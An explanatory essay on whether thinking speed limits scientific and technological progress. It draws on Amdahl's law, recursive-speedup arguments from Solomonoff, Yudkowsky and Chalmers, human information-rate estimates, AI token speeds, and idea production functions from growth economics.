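# Whether processing speed limits the pace of scientific and technological progress

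## What it would mean for thinking speed to limit progress

Scientific and technological progress comes from research, which takes more than thinking. A biologist reads, forms a guess, designs an experiment and interprets the result, but she also waits for cells to grow, for reagents to arrive and for a committee to approve her protocol. Nobody has found a way to make her brain work much faster. Computers have sped up for decades, though, and AI systems now do some of the thinking in research, which raises the question of how much faster progress would be if thinking sped up. Processing speed here means how fast a brain or a machine carries out the steps of thinking. A nonbiological mind is any system that thinks on hardware other than a living brain, such as an AI model or an emulated brain, which is a computer simulation detailed enough to behave as the original would.

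In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short answer to the question "What will change everything?", the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. By brain power he means nearly everything that makes people better at solving problems, including schooling, infant nutrition, spreadsheets, peer review and a larger population. He also notes that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, but he thinks that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter more than processing power. His wording therefore doesn't quite support the argument that progress is limited by how slow brains are and that faster machines will lift the limit.

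### Three claims that are easy to run together

At least three different claims travel under the idea that thinking speed limits progress.

The most modest claim is that faster thinking would speed progress up. This holds if thinking takes up a noticeable part of research time, and few people would deny it outright. The debate is about the size of the effect. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects some of the larger estimates, including one from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He expects 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine to fit into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up.

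A much stronger claim is that thinking speed is the main limit on progress today, ahead of instruments, data, money and permissions. Blekhman rejects this claim in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. He points to data agreements that universities' lawyers pass back and forth for months, the years it takes to train a scientist, and journals that need months to find willing reviewers. He argues that these physical, institutional and human processes set the pace of research, and that AI currently improves almost none of them.

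Another claim is that progress will fade without faster minds. Anyone who makes this forecast must believe that the present sources of progress are running down and that only faster minds could replace them.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If thinking takes up a fifth of the time in some field, doubling its speed would shorten every project by a tenth, which is a real gain, but thinking would be far from the main limit. Even if thinking speed is the main limit today, progress could continue indefinitely at the pace human brains allow. And the forecast of fading progress could come true even if laboratories now spend most of their time waiting for equipment, because problems could later become too hard for human thinkers to make progress on.

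### Binding constraints, serial speed and throughput

An input is a binding constraint if adding more of it, while the other inputs stay fixed, would noticeably speed up the result. In a bakery with four bakers and one small oven, trays of dough pile up waiting to be baked. A fifth baker would not increase output, but a second oven might nearly double it, and the bakers could then become the constraint. Whether an input binds therefore depends on how much there is of it and of the other inputs. Several inputs can also bind at once, each to some degree.

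Thinking can be fast because one thinker works quickly or because many work at once. Serial speed is how quickly a single thinker completes steps that must follow one another. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they had a clever way to divide the search.

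Throughput is the total amount of thinking that all thinkers do per unit of time. Ten teachers can mark 300 exam scripts in about a tenth of the time one teacher would need, although none of them reads any faster. Speeding up a single mind raises both serial speed and throughput, since a mind at ten times normal speed also does ten people's worth of thinking. Adding more minds raises throughput but not serial speed. Describing a computer as "faster" than a brain is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which of the two they mean.

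Bostrom's book, also called *Superintelligence* (2014), similarly sorts minds beyond the human level into three forms, only the first of which is purely a matter of processing speed. As *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects working together and does best on tasks that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the others, so all three could carry out the same tasks given enough time.

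His example of the speed form is a brain emulation on fast hardware. Milan quotes the passage from the book in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years. In the same passage, the 10,000-fold mind watches a friend drop a teacup, and the cup seems to take hours to reach the carpet. The fast mind has more time to think while the cup falls, but it can't make the cup fall faster. Much of research similarly depends on physical processes that faster thinking doesn't speed up.

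### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a formula for this situation. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a machine would bring disappointing gains, because some part of almost every program has to run one step after another. According to Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, he made the argument without writing down an equation. The modern version applies to any process in which one part gets faster and the rest does not. For research, let p be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s the factor by which thinking gets faster. Then:

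speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a project originally takes 1 unit of time and thinking takes p of it, everything else takes 1 − p. Making thinking s times faster cuts thinking time to p/s and leaves the rest unchanged. The project now takes p/s + (1 − p), so the speed-up, which is the old length divided by the new one, is 1 / (p/s + 1 − p).

If half of a two-year project is thinking, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the year of thought to about nine hours, but the other year would remain. With p = 0.5 and s = 1,000, the formula gives a speed-up of 1/0.5005, or just under 2, for the whole project. An infinitely fast mind would do hardly better, because the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/(1 − p) as s grows, and here that limit is 2.

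| Share of time spent thinking (p) | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

If thinking takes up half the time, making it ten times faster brings nearly all the possible benefit, and a further hundredfold increase adds almost nothing. Extreme serial speed is useful only where thinking takes up almost all the time. By the same formula, faster thinking alone could make biology ten times faster only if thinking takes up at least 90% of the time biology takes now. If it takes up less, AI would also have to speed up the remaining work or make some of it unnecessary.

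At the other extreme, *Superintelligence 6*, a post from the same reading group, gives the hypothetical example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend a couple of minutes a day searching, about 0.5% of their working hours, their work speeds up by a factor of roughly 1.0005. The improvement does feed back into the company that made it, but the effect is too small to notice.

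*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to a research project. It divides the time that AI can compress by an acceleration factor and adds back the time that it can't. A 36-month project with three incompressible months shrinks to 3.6 months at best, a tenfold gain. Even if the other 33 months took no time, the gain would be only twelvefold.

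Amdahl's formula can also treat thinking as the part that stays slow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work that people share with AI agents, where the agents take over the routine tasks and humans still have to think about whatever is new in the job. The algebra is the same, but the practical lesson is nearly the opposite, because human thinking holds the project back under that division of labour. The result therefore depends heavily on what is counted in p, which must also be measured as a share of elapsed time. If a chemist thinks while a reaction runs, thinking faster does not make the reaction end sooner.

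Amdahl's law is limited because it covers only a fixed list of steps. A faster thinker might take on more projects in the same period, a point that *The Novelty Bottleneck* credits to Gustafson's law, a counterpart of Amdahl's. The thinker might also change the steps. *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, prompted a debate about this second possibility. The forecasters imagined an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, they wrote, progress could more than double, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. An April 2025 post, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, quotes this and replies that research consists of many different activities, and that better choices in one will not make up for every delay in the others.

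*Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* concedes that the original post misread what the forecast meant by a superhuman AI researcher, but still finds the forecast's very high speed-up factors hard to accept. The forecasters seem to be right on the narrow point, because Amdahl's ceiling applies to doing the same work faster, and a mind with a thousand times longer to think between experiments would probably not run the same experiments. Amdahl's formula can't tell us how many of those experiments it could do without.

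### The argument from ever faster designers

The most dramatic case for the importance of thinking speed is one in which computers do the research that improves computers. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once machines could do as much work as all the human computer scientists, the community would have effectively doubled, and the halving time would drop to two years. As computing got cheaper, the same budget would then buy still more machine researchers.

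Solomonoff wrote this as two equations. Let c be the size of the community, people and machines together, with the human community counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = k·c,

where k is (ln 2)/4, the value that reproduces a doubling every four years when c stays at 1. For any positive R, c reaches infinity after a finite time. If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much machine capacity as the whole human community has, this takes about 4.6 years. At a tenth of that budget it takes about 11. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity and remarked that when one turns up in science it usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He did think a hundredfold growth of the community within those 11 years was very likely.

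What grows in this model is the number of researchers, so it is an argument about throughput. The version about serial speed is easier to find in a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. It opens with three sentences that Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduces. Computing speed doubles every two years. It doubles every two years of work. It doubles every two subjective years of work, meaning two years as the designers themselves experience them. Now let the designers be AIs that run on the computers they design. They need two years for the first doubling. After it they think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years pass in one calendar year, the two after that in six months, and so on:

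2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Each term is half the one before, so the infinitely many terms add up to a finite total, and speed passes every limit within four years. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, and says either could happen without the other. He accepts that physics prevents the series from continuing forever. But he thinks human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so even a series that stops early could carry speed far past the human level in a fairly short time.

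The problem is in the three opening sentences. The first reports a trend, and the second reasonably attributes it to work. The third measures that work only in the designers' subjective time, which leaves out everything in a two-year chip cycle except thought. Building a factory, etching a wafer and testing a prototype take subjective time only in the sense that the designers have to wait for them. *Superintelligence 6* reports Kevin Kelly's objection to such arguments, which is that these slower processes would quickly limit progress.

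Amdahl's law shows how the time not spent thinking changes the sum. Suppose thinking takes up half of each two-year cycle. That half shrinks as before, but every doubling still takes at least one year, so the total time grows without limit instead of approaching four years. Ten doublings take about 12 years, compared with 20 at the old pace and just under 4 in Yudkowsky's series. If thinking makes up 90% of the cycle, ten doublings take between five and six years, and from then on speed doubles roughly every two and a half months. That is still very fast, but it is steady exponential growth. Any fixed delay that thinking cannot shorten, however small, rules out an explosion in the strict sense, in which speed becomes infinite by a finite date.

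Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's essay is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends. In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers receiving computers from ten years in the future, in sealed boxes, and rejected the idea that chip progress would then run ten times faster. This case is a little different, since better tools don't make the engineers themselves think faster, but it does count against any simple link between the speed of computers and the speed at which people improve them.

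In the series, every doubling also takes the same amount of thought, two subjective years. If each doubling instead took twice as much thought as the last, the designers' doubled speed would only offset the extra thought, and computers would keep doubling every two years. Economists use an equation called an idea production function to relate research effort and existing technology to the rate of progress.

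## How fast brains and machines process information

Bostrom's remark that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one compares single neurons. Research is done by whole brains and, lately, whole AI models, and the speed gap between those is much smaller. Its size depends heavily on which human activity the model is compared with.

### Neurons and reactions

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the average firing rate in the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer, at a few spikes per second. The cells that carry signals out of the eye can fire about 50 times per second in response to strong stimuli. Spikes travel at speeds from about 1 metre per second in thin, bare nerve fibres to about 100 metres per second in the thickest insulated ones. At 10 metres per second, a signal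 takes a hundredth of a second to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Light in a glass fibre travels about 2,000 kilometres in that time.

A complete reaction takes longer, because the signal has to pass through many neurons and then move a muscle. Eleven people followed a moving target on a screen in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021). The delay between seeing and moving was about 230 to 270 milliseconds for ten of them and around 380 for the eleventh.

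Fast or accurate nerve signalling takes extra space and energy, as *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019) points out. In a bare fibre, speed grows only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes a fibre four times as thick, with sixteen times the volume. Insulation improves this trade-off, but thicker fibres still push neurons further apart, so signals have further to travel.

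Energy is also limited. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, notes that signalling between neurons takes a lot of energy, yet solving a hard problem raises the brain's energy use only slightly. The brain seems to use most of its energy regardless of how hard it is working. An animal with faster neurons would probably need more energy all day, including the many hours when the extra speed didn't help it.

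Evolution may not have favoured much more speed. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes how mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their rhythms kept roughly the same frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that muscles may help to set these frequencies. Muscle proteins are much the same across mammals, and a command that arrives long before the muscle can act on it is of little use. Zheng and Meister similarly suggest that our ancestors lived in surroundings slow enough for human speed to be sufficient. These are conjectures about evolutionary history, and they don't rule out building something faster.

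### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's best-known estimate is that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second, while their senses gather about a billion bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one thing from about a million (2²⁰).

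Their main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 a second, and a word averages about 5 characters. The remaining step is to work out how much information a character carries. Information theory measures this by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next character, and the sum runs over all of them. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, a character would carry about 4.8 bits and the typist would reach 48 bits per second. But English is highly predictable. A reader who has seen "q" expects "u", and can often guess the second half of a word from the first. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that an English character carries only about 1 bit. So:

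2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists rely on the predictability of ordinary text, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters. The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't affect the text.

Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other activities from nearly a century of experiments and competitions.

| Activity | Bits per second |
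|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (record) | 4.9 |
| Choosing the right response to a signal | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Copy-typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Moving the hand quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards (record) | 17.7 |
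| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Rubik's Cube contests suggest that people take in information slowly even when their fingers aren't involved. In the blindfolded event, the player first studies the cube, then solves it without seeing it. One record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second, without having to solve anything yet. Players also tend to split their time about equally between looking and turning, which would be odd if the hands were much slower than the eyes.

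Zheng and Meister estimate sensory input from the eye's cone cells, which detect colour. One cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. That is about 100 million times as much information as a person uses. Even a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few spikes per second at about 2 bits per spike, transmits roughly as much information as the whole person's behaviour does.

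The discrepancy arises partly because the senses work in parallel, while deliberate thought proceeds one step at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one by one. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, and that nobody knows why they can't. For one person doing a task that needs attention, serial speed and throughput are therefore nearly the same. A person who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

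### What the estimate leaves out

The figures in the table differ by a factor of ten, partly because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites two estimates for human language, 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the higher figure ignores much of the redundancy in speech. This threefold difference hardly matters against a gap of 100 million, but it matters a good deal when comparing a person talking with an AI model that writes twenty times faster.

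Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, calls the result "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but he objects that the estimate omits what the brain does without conscious attention. He thinks that including processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture would take about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, 10 positions for each and 10 readings a second. This figure is surely too high for real movement, because the calculation treats every joint as independent and every position as equally likely. Sauerbrei's objection is still valid, but balance and posture have little to do with how fast anyone does research.

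A more serious problem for this question is that the estimate measures the output of thinking, which is a poor guide to the computation behind it. A chess player who takes ten minutes to choose among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, however hard she thought. Zheng and Meister themselves mention AlexNet, an image-recognition program that needs 650,000 artificial neurons to reduce a picture of 1.2 million bits to a 10-bit label. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites an older estimate by Ralph Merkle that the brain performs 10¹² to 10¹⁵ logical operations per second in total. That would be at least 100 billion operations for every bit of behaviour.

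Researchers disagree about whether people's conscious thought runs faster than their behaviour. Zheng and Meister argue that the feeling of a much richer inner life is an illusion. A person could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so she feels as if she were having them all at once. Jiang regards the rate of conscious thought as an open empirical question, since all the existing estimates come from behaviour carried out through the body. Jiang's caution seems right, because these estimates measure how quickly people can take in instructions or express decisions, and largely don't measure how quickly they reason in between.

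The rate may not be constant either. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices, which implies a fixed time per bit. Zheng and Meister give a rate of 5 bits per second for such experiments, or about 200 milliseconds for each extra bit. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) reported that each extra bit added only 32 milliseconds when people responded to a sequence with a hidden structure.

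Lam and Zénon questioned the constant rate more directly. They varied how predictable their moving target was, and separated the movements people could have anticipated from the corrections they made after a surprise. The corrections carried about 1 bit per second when the target was easy to predict and up to 12 when it was hard. People apparently put in effort where it improves their performance. Ten bits per second therefore looks more like the rate of somebody working at full effort than the mind's constant rate. Zheng and Meister also say that people need it only in the worst situations.

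### How fast a machine could be

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg (2018) asked how much faster computation could become before reaching a physical limit. Semiconductor and optical devices can already switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Above roughly 10¹⁵ changes of state per second, the energy involved exceeds that of the chemical bonds holding the material together, and the device starts to break up. He estimated that current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than this limit.

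Quantum mechanics sets a more remote limit. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so more energy permits faster change. A one-kilogram computer that turned its entire mass into energy for computing could carry out about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Sandberg notes that its matter would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang, so the number is only an upper limit.

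Communication has much less room to improve. Optical fibres carry signals at about 70% of the speed of light, and radio waves travel at nearly the full speed. Engineers can still send more data at once, but they can't make the first bit arrive much sooner. A 40,000-kilometre round trip to the other side of the world takes about 190 milliseconds in fibre, not much less than a human reaction time. A processor running at 3 billion cycles per second would go through 570 million cycles in that time. Light travels only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a machine whose parts must all exchange signals within a nanosecond has to be small. A very fast mind would therefore have to be compact, and replies from distant colleagues or instruments would take extremely long relative to its own speed.

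Physical limits allow faster processors, but engineers may not build them soon. The clock rates of ordinary processors have stayed at a few billion cycles per second since the mid-2000s. Most of the growth in computing power since then has come from doing more operations in parallel, which raises throughput far more than serial speed.

### How fast AI models write

A language model generates text one token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the hardware must go through a large number of the model's weights, the stored numbers that encode what it learned in training. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) explains that moving these weights in and out of memory is the bottleneck for large models on ordinary AI chips. As a result, a chip that runs billions of cycles per second may deliver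 well under a hundred tokens per second to a user.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens per second. This is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Er, who writes for Cerebras, which makes the service's chips, says it is 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which implies a speed of about 68 for Fable 5. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports 78.1 tokens per second for the leading model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Smaller models can run much faster, and SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025) reports about 3,000 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120B.

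Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page of test results for one of OpenAI's models, equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages. If an A4 page holds 500 words, a token is worth about three-quarters of a word, which is also the usual rule of thumb for English. The last column of the table below uses a comfortable narration speed of 160 words a minute, a figure from Zheng and Meister.

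| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 2,400 | 15 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | 3,100 | 19 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 | 3,500 | 22 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 210 times |
| gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras chips | about 3,000 | 135,000 | 840 times |

Newer models have since overtaken these. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. OpenAI also offers an ultrafast version of GPT-6.2 Sol, which its chief executive singled out for praise in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

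Human speeds vary just as much. People read English at about 28 to 45 characters per second, or 340 to 540 words a minute, so standard GPT-5.6 Sol writes only five to seven times faster than a person reads. It writes 20 times faster than the expert typist copies. Composing is harder than copying, and an author who finishes a thousand words in an eight-hour day averages about two words a minute, which makes the same model more than a thousand times faster. Models also read faster than they write, because they can process input text largely in parallel. GPT-6 Astra accepts up to a million tokens at once, which would take a person between 23 and 37 hours to read.

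### Why the ratio is not a ratio of research speed

None of these ratios shows how much sooner a piece of research would be finished. A rough formula for the time that one useful step takes is:

time per useful step = (N/v + w) / q

N is the number of tokens the model generates in one attempt and v is its speed in tokens per second. The term w covers everything else in the attempt, such as running code, waiting for a database or having a person check the result. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, so if attempts are independent, getting a success takes 1/q attempts on average.

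Suppose a model's attempt at a step takes 10,000 tokens and five minutes of other work, and succeeds half the time. At 54 tokens per second, the model needs about 16 minutes on average to complete the step. At 750 tokens per second it needs a little over 10, so generating tokens about fourteen times faster makes the step only about one and a half times faster. A model that ran at 54 tokens per second but always succeeded would need about 8 minutes, less than the faster model.

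Models differ widely in how many tokens they generate. GPT-6 Astra generated 42 million in Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, where the median for comparable models was 62 million, so at equal token speed it would finish about a third sooner than the median model. Many of these tokens are reasoning that the model writes before its answer. If a model running at the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 500-token reply, the user receives about 375 words after more than six minutes, half the pace of the typist. Artificial Analysis's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* therefore includes a measure of the wait for the first token of the answer, including reasoning time.

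In Cerebras's own tests, finished work sped up by less than token generation did. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Ultrafast was therefore seven times as fast overall, although it generated tokens eleven times as fast. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Ultrafast was 5.6 times as fast as the same model at standard speed. If it generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that token generation took up about 88% of the original time. Even instant generation would then have made the tasks less than nine times as fast. Cerebras sells the chips and has an incentive to choose tasks that suit them, so other work may well speed up less.

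Faster models can also produce worse output. The programmer Simon Willison compared a very fast OpenAI coding model with the regular GPT-5.3 Codex using their drawings of a pelican on a bicycle. The fast model drew an orange duck fused with the bicycle, and the slower one drew a much better pelican. One drawing from each model is weak evidence, but the trade-off is familiar, since high speed has usually meant using a smaller model. Ultrafast avoids this trade-off by running the same large model on different chips. Even a very capable model can work quickly on the wrong task. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

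OpenAI reports that its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and check the results the next morning, and that with Ultrafast they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. That would be a large gain, but it is possible only where the model spent much of the night generating output.

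## How research effort turns into growth in economic models

An AI system that fits several rounds of experiments into a working day gets more research done. How much this speeds up technological progress, and for how long, depends on how much each extra unit of research still achieves. Economists study this by modeling research as a kind of production, with effort as the input and better technology as the output.

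Economic models of growth start from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) gives the example of office computers. Giving a million workers a computer takes a million computers, but somebody has to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and a world with more researchers can be richer per person. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this observation in 1990 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2018.

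### The idea production function

The equation at the centre of these theories is the idea production function:

growth of A = θ S^λ A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, and its growth is the percentage change per year, so an improvement from 100 to 101 counts the same as one from 200 to 202. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually measure A by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) admit in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that defining ideas by percentage improvements is a convenience, and that their title should strictly ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

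S is research effort per year, so it measures throughput. Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the idea to AI, measuring its research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much.

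The exponent λ determines how much faster technology grows when more research effort goes in at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes technology grow twice as fast. If λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is lost, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.75, a hundredfold increase in effort makes technology grow only about thirty times as fast.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research productivity is growth divided by effort. When λ is 1, it equals θA^(−β), so it falls as technology improves. If β is 3.1, doubling A divides research productivity by 2^3.1, or about 8.6, so the next 1% of improvement takes about 8.6 times as much effort as 1% took before. The constant θ converts units of effort into growth and includes the effect of anything the other terms leave out, such as the quality of universities.

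Romer's original equation is the case where λ = 1 and β = 0, so A grows at the rate θS. A fixed number of researchers can then keep technology growing at the same rate forever, and permanently doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones objected in 1995 that research effort in the United States had increased enormously while growth had stayed level or slowed. He proposed a β above zero, so that effort has to keep rising to keep growth steady.

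The two versions predict very different growth if research effort stops increasing. Suppose technology is growing at 1.3% a year when that happens. In Romer's version, growth continues at 1.3%, and after a century technology is 3.7 times better. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, growth keeps slowing but never reaches zero. After a century it is below 0.3% a year, and technology is only 1.7 times better.

Some economists defended Romer's result by arguing that research productivity is constant for each product and that a growing economy has more products to improve. Bloom and colleagues therefore also measured research productivity for individual products, and found it falling in nearly every case.

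### Steady growth

Let n be the yearly growth rate of research effort and g the growth rate of technology. For g to stay constant, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so that the extra effort offsets the extra difficulty. S^λ grows at λn and A^β grows at βg. Setting them equal gives:

g = λn/β

With effort growing at 4% a year, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology grows at about 1.3% a year. The size of the research workforce doesn't appear in the formula. A world with twice as many researchers has better technology at any given date, but its technology doesn't grow faster unless the number of researchers also grows faster.

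The value of β is uncertain. Bloom and colleagues put it at 3.4 for the US economy in their 2017 draft, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite 3.1 from the same team's work. Jones rounds it to 3. In their *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019), Bloom and colleagues get 2.5 or 2.6 when they use a different wage series to convert research spending into a number of researchers. All these values assume that λ is 1, and all are far above Romer's value of zero.

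### What a one-off speed-up does

Suppose every researcher suddenly becomes s times as productive and stays that way. This could happen if they all thought faster and everything else in their work kept up. Research effort would jump by a factor of s and then keep growing at its old rate n.

Growth immediately jumps by a factor of s^λ. But faster progress makes ideas get harder to find faster, so growth falls back towards λn/β. Once growth has returned to its old rate, S^λ A^(−β) must be back at its old value. Since S^λ is s^λ times what it would have been without the increase in S, A^β must be too. Technology therefore ends up at s^(λ/β) times the level it would otherwise have reached.

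For a tenfold jump with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, that is 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1. At 1.3% a year, technology would have needed some 57 years to make the same gain. The path in between follows from solving the equation. After t years, technology is better than it would have been by a factor of

[s^λ − (s^λ − 1)e^(−λnt)]^(1/β)

which gives these figures for the tenfold jump:

| Years after the jump | Growth per year | Technology compared with the old path | Years ahead of the old path |
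|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 1.0 times | 0 |
| 1 | 9.6% | 1.1 times | 8 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.4 times | 24 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.6 times | 34 |
| 20 | 2.2% | 1.8 times | 44 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 2.0 times | 54 |
| Long run | 1.3% | 2.1 times | 57 |

The first decade would bring about 44 years' worth of progress. But half of the extra growth would be gone in less than two and a half years, and a century later growth would be almost back to normal. In Romer's version, with effort otherwise constant, growth would stay at 13% forever. After 50 years, technology would be about 350 times as good as on the old path, compared with twice as good in the table.

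A more direct way to get the 57-year lead is to divide the logarithm of the final gain, (λ/β) ln s, by the growth rate, λn/β. Both λ and β cancel, leaving (ln s)/n. Research effort growing at 4% a year would have reached ten times its present level in about 57 years anyway. The jump brings that level forward, and technology gradually catches up with it. Each further factor of ten adds 57 years, so a millionfold jump gives a lead of only about 340 years.

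The boost fades faster when β is higher. Jones considers an economy whose technology is growing at 2% a year when its long-run rate is 1%. If β is 3, the extra growth halves in 14 years. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 0.2 for the density of computer chips, and at that value the extra growth takes 203 years to halve. Where ideas get harder to find only slowly, a single improvement in thinking speed could raise growth for many generations.

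Thinking speed has to keep rising to raise growth permanently. If it rises at a rate r, effort grows at n + r and steady growth becomes λ(n + r)/β. With the values used above, doubling researchers' speed every ten years would eventually raise growth from 1.3% to about 3.5% a year. If the doubling stopped, growth would gradually fall back.

Jones makes a similar point about education. More years of schooling make researchers more productive, but only by a limited amount, because people can spend only so many years in school. He doubts that better education could replace growth in the number of researchers. Human thinking speed is also limited, but the throughput of machines has kept rising.

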